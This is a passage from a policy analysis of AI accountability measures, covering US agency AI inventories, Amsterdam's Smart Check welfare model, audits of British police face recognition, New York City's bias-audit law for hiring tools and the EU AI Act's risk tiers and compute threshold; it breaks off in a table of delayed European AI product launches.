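Official statements didn't always match the inventories either. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department's inventory had no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses.

Few waivers appeared, although they had looked like the obvious loophole. In the clearest example, the Energy Department waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had also classed the tool as not high-impact, so it is unclear why the tool needed a waiver. Agencies may have had little use for waivers because they could relabel a system or miss the deadline.

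The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had neither answered FedScoop nor posted an updated inventory. Homeland Security matters most because its agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by searching a database. The memo required the department to put the safeguards in place or stop using the app, but the department missed the deadline and kept using it. Weeks of partial government shutdown may explain some of the delay, but agencies had known about similar requirements for two years.

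### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The North American inventories mostly contain agencies' own descriptions of their systems. Much more is known about one Dutch system, because the city of Amsterdam gave journalists access to its model and test results. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published their joint findings in June 2025.

The system, called Smart Check, flagged welfare applications that an investigator should examine for fraud or error. Dutch officials had good reason to be careful after an earlier scandal in which the national tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Families with foreign backgrounds suffered disproportionately.

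Amsterdam trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 pieces of information, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The city excluded gender, nationality and age. It also chose a type of model that shows how much each factor adds to the score, so that staff could see why an application scored high.

The city did most of what an ethics checklist would recommend. It assessed the risks, tested for bias, hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the work and consulted outside experts. It also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included people on benefits and their advocates. The council strongly opposed the project.

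The first bias tests showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants with non-Western backgrounds more often than others. Leaving out nationality hadn't prevented this, probably because the past investigations reflected officials' suspicions and because other information can stand in for nationality. The team changed how much different past cases counted in training, and most of the gap disappeared.

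In April 2023 the city began a three-month pilot with real applicants. Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at picking out the applications that needed investigation. It was also biased again, this time against Dutch citizens and women, whom it wrongly flagged more often. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. Amsterdam had spent roughly €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

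This can be read as a success for responsible procedure. The city set out to learn whether the model was fair and useful, found that it was neither, and stopped before using it on everyone. Few of the American agencies could point to as clear a result. The five years of work and half a million euros were well spent if the alternative was another benefits scandal.

But Smart Check had already passed the earlier checks, including the corrected bias test, before the pilot began. It was stopped mainly because of the pilot's comparison with caseworkers on new applications, which many ethics checklists don't require. A team could answer every question on Canada's form without running such a comparison, though the directive does require some testing for bias before launch.

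Members of the Participation Council objected to treating people who ask for help as possible fraudsters, and doubted that the city needed an algorithm for this at all. Bias tests don't address that objection. If Smart Check had flagged every group equally and outperformed the caseworkers, the council's complaint would have been just as strong, but the city would probably have gone ahead.

The critics are right that a checklist can't settle whether a system should exist. How much suspicion welfare applicants should face is a political choice. But applicants still face suspicion without the algorithm. After the pilot ended, caseworkers went on choosing whom to investigate, and the first version of the model had learned its bias from investigations that people had chosen.

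The tests were useful to both sides because they gave a city official evidence for stopping that he might not have found in the council's objections alone. They couldn't give the council a veto, and a compulsory checklist would have given it one only if the city had written a veto into the checklist.

### Minimum standards for police face recognition

Under the checklists in Canada, the US and Amsterdam, the agency that wanted a system also judged it. In October 2022 an outside researcher, Evani Radiya-Dixit of the University of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, assessed three uses of face recognition by British police. Her *A Sociotechnical Audit* scored them using a scorecard based on legal and ethical requirements.

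Two of these were live systems, in which cameras scan passers-by and compare their faces with a watch list. The Metropolitan Police ran one in London, and South Wales Police ran the other. The third was a phone app that South Wales officers could use to identify someone they had stopped. The scorecard covered the law, technical reliability, human decisions, and expertise and accountability. Its questions included whether the force had published figures on the race and gender of people it arrested, and whether an independent body with real power oversaw the system.

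All three uses failed to meet the minimum standards. The audit recommended a ban on police face recognition in public places.

Radiya-Dixit worked largely from what the forces had disclosed, so a force could fail an item because it hadn't published the work that met it. This is a weakness if the purpose is to measure how well the software performs. It matters less for accountability, since the public can't rely on a safeguard that the police won't disclose.

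In August 2020 the Court of Appeal had already found some of the same problems when it ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully. The force's policies left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watch list and where to place the cameras, its data protection assessment was inadequate, and it hadn't done enough to check the software for racial or sexual bias. The force stopped using the technology, revised its policies and later started again. The ruling thus delayed deployment, whereas the Cambridge audit was not legally binding.

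Police have since greatly expanded their use of live face recognition. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests after live face recognition alerts. It counted ten false alerts, eight of them involving Black people. Ten is very few for so many scans, but too few to show how much of the racial gap came from the software and how much from the watch lists or the places police chose to scan.

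The improvement in accuracy weakens one of the arguments for a ban, but not the legal ones. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a new legal framework for police face recognition, having accepted that the existing patchwork of laws was hard to follow. It didn't ask the police to stop using the technology in the meantime. In January 2026, before the consultation closed, the government announced it would increase the number of live face recognition vans from 10 to 50.

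## New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools, from 2021

The Cambridge audit of police face recognition had no legal force, but New York City made independent bias audits compulsory for some hiring software. The city council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial AI systems. The audits centre on the impact ratio, a statistic US regulators had already used for decades.

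### The four-fifths rule

Under US law, an employer can be liable for a hiring practice that disadvantages one group, even if nobody intended to discriminate. This is called disparate impact. In 1978 federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for spotting it. They divide each group's selection rate (the share of its applicants who pass) by the rate of the group with the highest one. The result is the group's impact ratio, and the agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of disparate impact.

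Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job. The software advances 60 men (30%) and 46 women (23%), so the women's impact ratio is 23/30, or 0.77, which is below the 0.80 threshold. If it advanced two more women, their rate would rise to 24% and the ratio to 0.80, which meets the threshold.

An employer can be sued even if the ratio is above 0.8, and may be able to defend a ratio below 0.8 by showing that the test measures something the job needs.

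The rule ignores sample size. In the failing example, a gap of seven points or more would occur by chance about one time in nine even if the software treated men and women alike. With 2,000 applicants of each sex, rates of 30% and 24% would pass the rule but almost certainly reflect a real difference. The rule can also hide a large gap in rejection rates when most applicants advance. If 90% of men and 72% of women advance, the ratio is exactly 0.80, but the software rejects women almost three times as often as men.

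The audit does not test validity, which is whether the software picks people who can do the job. Choosing applicants at random would produce impact ratios close to 1 in a large enough pool. A good ratio for women also doesn't show how the software treats older or disabled applicants.

Combining different jobs can hide bias too. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of 4 million applications for 1,700 positions, in which one vendor's software screened every application. The overall figures looked balanced. But 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for positions where the software breached the four-fifths rule against their group. A co-author gave the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

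| Job | Black applicants advanced | White applicants advanced | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Finance | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

### Vendors that aimed for 0.8

Some vendors were adjusting their products to the four-fifths rule before New York passed its law. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) examined what 18 vendors of algorithmic hiring assessments said publicly about bias. Some described building a model, testing it for disparate impact, removing or reducing the influence of the information that caused any disparity, and testing it again.

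This is decent evidence that the federal rule worked as a binding minimum for some products. The vendors changed their software, and they had a commercial reason to, since their customers could be sued. But the study relied on the vendors' own descriptions, so it doesn't show how much the ratios improved.

The evidence for a ceiling effect is weaker. Once a vendor has adjusted a model to reach 0.8, the rule gives it no reason to aim for 0.95. The vendor also has little reason to check whether the model predicts job performance equally well for each group, a problem that Raghavan and colleagues raised. But showing a ceiling effect would require evidence that vendors had been aiming higher and then settled for 0.8, and the study didn't follow any vendor over time.

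### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar methods to score, rank or classify people for hiring or promotion. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

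Two employers can therefore buy the same software and have different duties. An employer that ranks applicants mainly by their scores needs an audit, but one that tells recruiters to weigh the score equally with experience and education doesn't. Outsiders can't easily check whether the recruiters follow that instruction.

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) traces this definition partly to lobbying. In the 46 comments that the department received in its last round of rule-making, civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, warning that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. The city kept the test, as industry groups wanted.

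An employer that uses a covered tool must have had it independently audited within the past year. The auditor can't have a financial stake in the employer or in the result. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, with selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool scores candidates, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scored above the median. The summary may leave out the ratio for any group under 2% of the data. The employer must also tell candidates in advance that it will use the tool.

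Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. At the top rate, a year-long violation would cost $547,500. The law doesn't make clear whether each system, applicant or job advertisement counts as a separate violation.

The law sets no pass mark. An employer whose audit produces an impact ratio of 0.3 can keep using the software as long as it publishes the figure. The city hoped that disclosure would lead job seekers to avoid biased tools and employers to demand better ones.

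An employer that publishes a ratio below 0.8 gives regulators and rejected applicants evidence for a federal discrimination case. Such a case could cost far more than the city's fines, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client with a bad result not to publish it.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for employers' bias audits for *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained them to search as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. After checking the results and contacting the companies, the researchers had audits from 18 of 391 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Only 11 employers had published both.

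The study can't show whether the roughly 95% of employers without a public audit were breaking the law. Such an employer might not use this kind of software, or might use it in a way that falls outside the law's definition. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it decided not to publish. The students could also have missed a page, and they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are in breach.

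Of the 26 employers that completed a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and they may have been right. The sample also leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weaker evidence about shops, warehouses and other employers that fill large numbers of lower-paid jobs.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But *Auditing Work* reports that auditors said many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule, and that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Another employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups but took it down before the study began. It didn't reply when the researchers asked about the audit.

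Quite a few companies published unfavourable figures, though we don't know how many withheld worse ones. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) used a larger collection of 116 audits, published up to early November 2024, which took hundreds of hours to find. Of these, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because that study counted individual ratios, while this one counted audits, and one low ratio out of 20 is enough to put an audit in the 53%. The samples also differ, since Gerchick and colleagues searched for another year and included audits posted by vendors.

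### What the numbers leave out

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the calculation. Suppose 50 more people had joined the 200 men and 200 women in the earlier example without giving their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 48 out of 250, or 19.2%, and their ratio would fall from 0.80 to 0.64. If the software instead advanced all 50 women, the women's rate would be 39.2%, higher than the men's.

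Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is unrealistic, because the missing applicants won't all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%. This is still only the share of ratios that could have been below 0.8.

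Using the median can also hide bias. An employer that interviews only the top 5% of scorers could publish an audit in which men and women are equally likely to beat the median, even if almost everyone in the top 5% is a man. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same software, so an audit can contain little or no data from the employer that posts it. Pooling can hide the kind of bias that the Stanford study found in individual positions.

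If there isn't enough real data, an auditor may use test data. One auditor used a random number function to generate scores for fake applicants. Random scores will usually produce healthy ratios because they don't depend on the software or on anyone's race or sex.

Some vendors and auditors still made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features weren't "influenced by any biases". One auditor said tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool on any point.

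### The auditors' difficulties

For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked under the new system in the second half of 2023. Most of the auditors liked the aim of the law but didn't think it worked well. One auditor called the law "the first pancake", which always comes out badly but makes the later ones better.

Auditors often had trouble getting data. The law places its duties on the employer, but the vendor usually holds the data and doesn't have to hand it over. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Others ran into confidentiality agreements. Some employers hadn't recorded ethnicity or sex and thought this meant their tools couldn't be biased. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the US population is.

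An auditor also pointed out that the city gave so little guidance on choosing data that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick the rows that gave "stellar results". The auditor said they would never do this, but a reader of the published summary couldn't tell whether the data had been picked that way.

The interviewees disagreed about what makes an auditor independent. Some also sold advice on fixing the problems they found, while others thought this would compromise their independence. US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, but Local Law 144 has no such rule. For some early audits, employers used another of their own departments, reasoning that it was independent enough.

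There is a reasonable case for letting auditors advise the employers they audit. One auditor said that working closely with clients improved the clients' records and therefore the audit. An auditor who helps a company collect better data may achieve more than a strict one who receives poor data and leaves. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who hopes to sell further services has a reason to be lenient.

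### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

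Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how the companies posted their results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but the two accounts agree on the main findings.

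The 17 are potential violations, so the city might have cleared some after a proper investigation. But the gap is large, and the department had picked the easiest companies to check. It took the 32 from lists that Cornell researchers and the ACLU had compiled of employers that had already published audits. Neither review measured how many employers should have published an audit and didn't.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers and received very few, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's information line. Three-quarters of their calls never reached the department, and the service told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

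Better call handling would help, but probably not much. Rejected applicants rarely know that software scored their application, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score, so they usually can't tell whether the law applies and are unlikely to report a violation.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of published audits and more use of the city's technical experts. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a way to find violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified.

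Those refusals undermine the department's defence. An agency that waits for complaints, receives hardly any and doesn't ask why has little basis for judging how common violations are. Limited resources are a better excuse, since a small team can't inspect every employer in New York, but the team could have followed up on 17 leads that someone else had found.

### What changed in 2026

Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026, weeks after the Comptroller's report. He chose Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run the department. Their first priorities were hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026).

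By November the department had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early interests and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. Law firms have an interest in making enforcement sound imminent, but the department does have more staff, which weakens the old argument that it lacked resources.

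No fine under Local Law 144 seems to have become public by early December 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation's August review discussed the Comptroller's findings at length but named no employer that the city had penalised. The department may be investigating cases or may have settled some privately. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

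The threat of federal enforcement behind the 0.8 line has also weakened. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo in June 2026 went further and argued that such enforcement contradicts the main law against job discrimination. Employers may become less afraid to publish bad ratios, but they also have less reason to improve them. Private lawsuits remain a risk. In the best-known case, Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, is suing the software company Workday, saying he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its tools.

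### Did any employer drop a tool?

One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, in order to comply with the law. This is probably the clearest effect on deployment on record for Local Law 144. But it comes from a single survey answer, and we can't tell whether New York applicants were better off, because the law doesn't require anyone to measure the bias of human recruiters.

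Other employers may have escaped the law's definition by having recruiters give a tool's score less weight, which is also a change in practice, or by only rewriting their description of the process, which is symbolic compliance. Published audits don't show which happened, because an employer in either position doesn't have to publish one.

Auditors saw smaller benefits inside companies. One told Groves and colleagues that clients reacted to bad results with something like the stages of grief. At first they insisted they had sent the wrong data, and eventually they accepted the problem. Another auditor described the audit to clients as a "golden opportunity" to change their organisation. The interviews don't show how often clients who accepted a problem then fixed or replaced their software.

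Wright and colleagues suggest that a better law could set a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. The audit would then have a consequence, and vendors' earlier behaviour suggests that some would adjust their products to meet the minimum. But a minimum alone could make the law's main weakness worse. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.7 can now comply by publishing that figure, even if it is embarrassing. If the city banned the tool, the employer would have a stronger reason to claim that its recruiters don't rely on it. The city would first need to settle which tools the law covers. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that gives candidates a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result.

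Other states have chosen different minimums. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not the AI has been audited. From October 2027, Connecticut's new law, which draws partly on New York's, will require employers to tell people about automated hiring tools. It doesn't require a bias audit, although courts hearing discrimination claims may consider an employer's own testing.

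## Risk tiers in the EU AI Act, from 2021

The European Union's AI Act also singles out hiring software, among other uses. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. New York's law concerns one statistic for one kind of tool, while the AI Act covers AI in general and sorts systems into tiers, mostly by what they are for. In July 2026, days before the main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin, the EU amended the Act with a second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

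### The tiers

Lawyers usually describe four tiers. The table follows the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Tier | Examples | What the law requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Some social scoring, scraping face images to build recognition databases, inferring emotions at work or school | Nobody may sell or use AI for these purposes, apart from listed exceptions | 2 February 2025, or 2 December 2026 for two newer bans |
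| High-risk systems | Ranking job applicants, deciding who gets public benefits, safety parts of some products | Risk management, suitable data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and security | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, and label or mark what it generates | 2 August 2026 |
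| Everything else | Spam filters, most video games | Almost nothing specific to AI | – |

A system can fall under two tiers at once. A chatbot that interviews job applicants would have to meet the high-risk requirements and tell applicants that it is a machine.

Some of the bans come with long lists of conditions. For example, police may use live face recognition in public places only to find a missing person, a victim of certain crimes or a suspect in a serious one, or to prevent an imminent threat to life. They also need approval from a judge or an independent authority. The expert group's red lines, which were dropped, had no such exceptions.

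The bottom tier did have one general duty, which was that companies had to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. The Omnibus replaced this with a duty to take measures that support literacy, without requiring anyone to guarantee a particular level. It also took some products out of the high-risk tier, because AI that only adds convenience or checks quality no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone.

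### Sorting a CV-screening tool

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs and ranks applicants for recruiters. Under the Act, the company is the provider and an employer that uses the software is the deployer. The provider has to classify the software in roughly four steps before selling it.

1. It checks the bans. Ranking CVs is legal, but a version that inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews would run into the ban on emotion recognition at work.
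2. It checks whether the software is a regulated product, or a safety part of one, that needs outside approval. A CV tool isn't.
3. It looks at Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas. The entry on recruitment covers software that filters applications or evaluates candidates, so the tool is high-risk unless the provider can claim an exemption.
4. It tests the tool against the exemption in Article 6(3).

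That exemption is for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they don't materially influence a decision. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*, the system must do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people, which includes predicting how well they would do a job, can never qualify.

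The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat CV rankings and labels such as "high fit" as high-risk even when recruiters are free to override them. The software only has to influence the decision appreciably. This closes most of the loophole that employers have under New York's law.

The draft does exempt other hiring tools that schedule interviews, confirm a lawyer's bar membership, or organise the information in CVs into a database that recruiters can search. The database is a difficult case because the draft classes a tool as high-risk if it takes a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, and produces a shortlist of matching people. A recruiter who types the same criteria into the exempt database and reads the first ten results has something very like that shortlist. The draft's explanation is muddled, since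 it describes the database as a narrow procedural task but cites the condition for preparatory work.

The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish even a draft until 19 May. The general part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

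A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before launch, register the system in an EU database, and show the reasoning to national authorities on request. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the registration. The final law, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left the four conditions unchanged and kept the registration, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

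But it removed two items from the registration form: the list of countries where the system is on sale, and a short summary of why the provider thinks the exemption applies. A journalist will be able to see that a company calls its CV software a narrow procedural task, but will have to ask the company for its reasons. An authority can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules, but it first has to notice the entry, and the summary would have made a weak claim easier to spot.

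### Who checks a high-risk system

In seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, the provider checks its own system. The maker of the CV ranker would set up a quality management system, compile the technical documents, check the product against the requirements and sign a declaration that it complies. It would then add the CE mark and register the product. It must keep the declaration for ten years in case an authority asks for it. Employers that use the ranker have separate duties, such as assigning someone to oversee it and telling applicants about it.

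In the eighth area, biometrics, a provider can avoid review by outside assessors, called notified bodies, only by following official technical standards. Notified bodies also assess AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

Under the AI Act, a company can't lawfully sell a high-risk system that fails the requirements, but the company itself decides whether the system meets them. New York's law is almost the reverse, since it requires an outside audit but sets no pass mark.

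The argument for self-assessment rests mainly on cost and capacity. In 2021 the Commission estimated that complying would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification could add another €3,000 to €7,500. Those sums are minor for a large software company but could matter to a start-up with several products. Few assessors have experience with AI. The Omnibus lets bodies that already assess products under other EU laws begin assessing high-risk AI before they are separately designated under the AI Act, though they must apply for that designation by January 2028. If every CV ranker and exam-marking program also had to be assessed by a notified body, small firms could wait months for an appointment.

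The argument against self-assessment is that people judge their own compliance generously, as Ontario's hospitals probably did with the surgical checklist and NASA did with its high-impact AI. A software company has a stronger motive to do this than either, because it would lose sales if it failed an assessment. Most of the documents also stay with the company unless an authority requests them.

In case self-assessment works badly, the Act lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. This power is sensible, but to use it well the Commission would need to know how accurate the self-assessments are, so national authorities would have to inspect many of them. Several countries were late even in setting up these authorities, which was one of the reasons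 the EU gave for postponing the high-risk duties.

### When following a standard is enough

Many of the high-risk requirements are vague. For example, a system must be accurate to an "appropriate" level, and its training data must be sufficiently representative. The details are supposed to come from harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, the law presumes that a system that follows it meets the requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it must then show that the method is good enough.

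This presumption could discourage developers from exceeding the minimum. If a standard amounts to level 5 on the scale of care used earlier, a developer at level 3 has a good reason to improve, but one at level 7 gets no extra legal protection for the last two levels. Its lawyers may even prefer that it do exactly what the standard describes, since anything unusual would need explaining.

The process also resembles the one Lauren Edelman found in American employment law, except that the AI Act provides for legal acceptance from the start. In 2021 the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that the standards organisations, which know far more about product safety than about fundamental rights, would do much of the real rule-making.

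A bias standard covering the CV ranker would either set a maximum gap between groups or leave the limit undefined. If it only required providers to measure the gap and record what they did about it, a provider could find an impact ratio of 0.6, document it and claim the presumption of conformity, yet still lose a discrimination case.

Supporters reply that a small company can't do much with the word "appropriate". With a standard, its engineers know what to test and record, and its customers can have some confidence in the result. The Commission also keeps some control, because it can decline to list a poor standard and can write its own specifications if the standards don't deal adequately with fundamental rights. And a legal minimum doesn't always lead the best performers to do less, as the cleaner pulp mills showed.

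Nobody can observe a ceiling effect yet because the high-risk duties haven't begun, but the delay shows how much companies and legislators rely on the standards. Companies had the legal requirements in 2024, but the standards were late, and the EU postponed the duties rather than make companies interpret the requirements without them.

### How reliably can anyone sort these systems?

The tiers only help if people can tell which one a system belongs to. In March 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, used the drafts of the Act then under negotiation to classify 106 AI systems that companies might use in departments such as human resources. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) found that 18% were high-risk, 42% were low-risk and 40% were unclear. The share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. According to the full report, the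 areas with unclear cases included employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

The final Act differs from those drafts. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* warns that these early classifications didn't account for the Article 6(3) exemption, and that the systems are mostly industrial and mostly from Germany and the rest of the EU. The exemption probably moved some of the unclear cases into the low-risk group, but it also added four conditions that people can dispute.

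*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a later study from the appliedAI Institute for Europe funded by the Bavarian digital ministry, had clearer results. Researchers used legal experts, a language model and manual checks to classify the riskiest product or use at each of 628 German AI start-ups.

| Result | Start-ups | Share of the 559 classified |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 0 | 0% |
| High-risk | 142 | 25.4% |
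| Transparency duties | 147 | 26.3% |
| Low-risk | 270 | 48.3% |
| Could not be classified | 69 | – |

The high-risk share across all 628 start-ups would be 23% if none of the 69 unclassified ones was high-risk, and 34% if all of them were. That range is much narrower than in 2023. It is still above the 5% to 15% of AI applications that the Commission expected in 2021 to be high-risk, but counting only each company's riskiest use raises the share.

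The two studies looked at different things, and the second used a team of specialists that an ordinary start-up doesn't have, so the smaller unclear group doesn't prove that the law became easier to apply. Unlike the researchers, a provider classifying its own product has something to lose from a high-risk result, so the share of systems that companies eventually register as high-risk could be well below 25%.

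### A compute test for general-purpose models

Sorting by purpose works badly for the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people use them for almost anything. The Act has separate rules for these general-purpose models, and those rules began to apply in August 2025. All providers have basic duties, such as documenting how they trained a model. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They can show that they comply by following an EU code of practice.

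The Act treats a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes this when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as multiplying two numbers. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will.

A common rule of thumb gives the approximate amount of computation, or compute:

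training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training at that scale took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the threshold.

Compute is a convenient criterion because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and a developer can calculate the figure before training finishes. It is also harder to dispute than a score on a test of dangerous abilities, which depends on who designed the test and how hard they tried to draw out those abilities. But compute measures an input to training, and developers keep finding ways to get more capable models from the same amount.

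The presumption covers Llama 3.1 but not DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released five months later, even though DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama on most of the benchmarks that DeepSeek published. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the threshold and less than a tenth of Llama's figure.

The count also leaves out the computation that a finished model uses to work through a difficult question, which can greatly improve its answers. The threshold also stays the same as the technology improves. A model that was among the best in 2024 may be ordinary two years later, but if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, the law still presumes that it matches the most advanced models.

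The Act provides ways to correct these errors. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. The Commission is also supposed to update the threshold when necessary, though the amended text of July 2026 still has the original number. A crude test with these corrections is defensible for choosing which models deserve a closer look. It would be a poor basis for deciding which models are safe to release, but the Act doesn't use it for that, since a provider whose model crosses the threshold takes on more duties and can still release it.

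### What has the Act stopped?

The first bans have applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine for breaking them is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. But the rules on fines took effect only in August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) dates the start of enforcement by its AI Office and the national authorities to 2 August 2026. Official action was therefore unlikely in the first 18 months, and we could learn little about whether companies obeyed from an absence of fines in that period.

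The study of German start-ups found no prohibited uses among the 559 it could classify. The bans may have already driven such products away, or very few German start-ups may ever have wanted to build them. The second seems more likely to me, since legislators mostly banned things that already had a terrible reputation.

Some of the practices the AI Act prohibits were already illegal. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face recognition database by scraping billions of photographs from the internet, which the Act now prohibits. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024, all under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

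Other laws also explain the best-known cases in which Europeans had to wait for an AI product.

| Product | What happened | Law involved |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023, until OpenAI added privacy information and controls | GDPR |
| Meta AI | Launch postponed in June 2024 after Ireland's regulator objected to training on Europeans' posts; arrived in March 2025 | GDPR |
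| Apple Intelligence | Held back from iPhones in the EU in 2024; arrived in spring 2025 | Digital Markets Act, a competition law, according to Apple |

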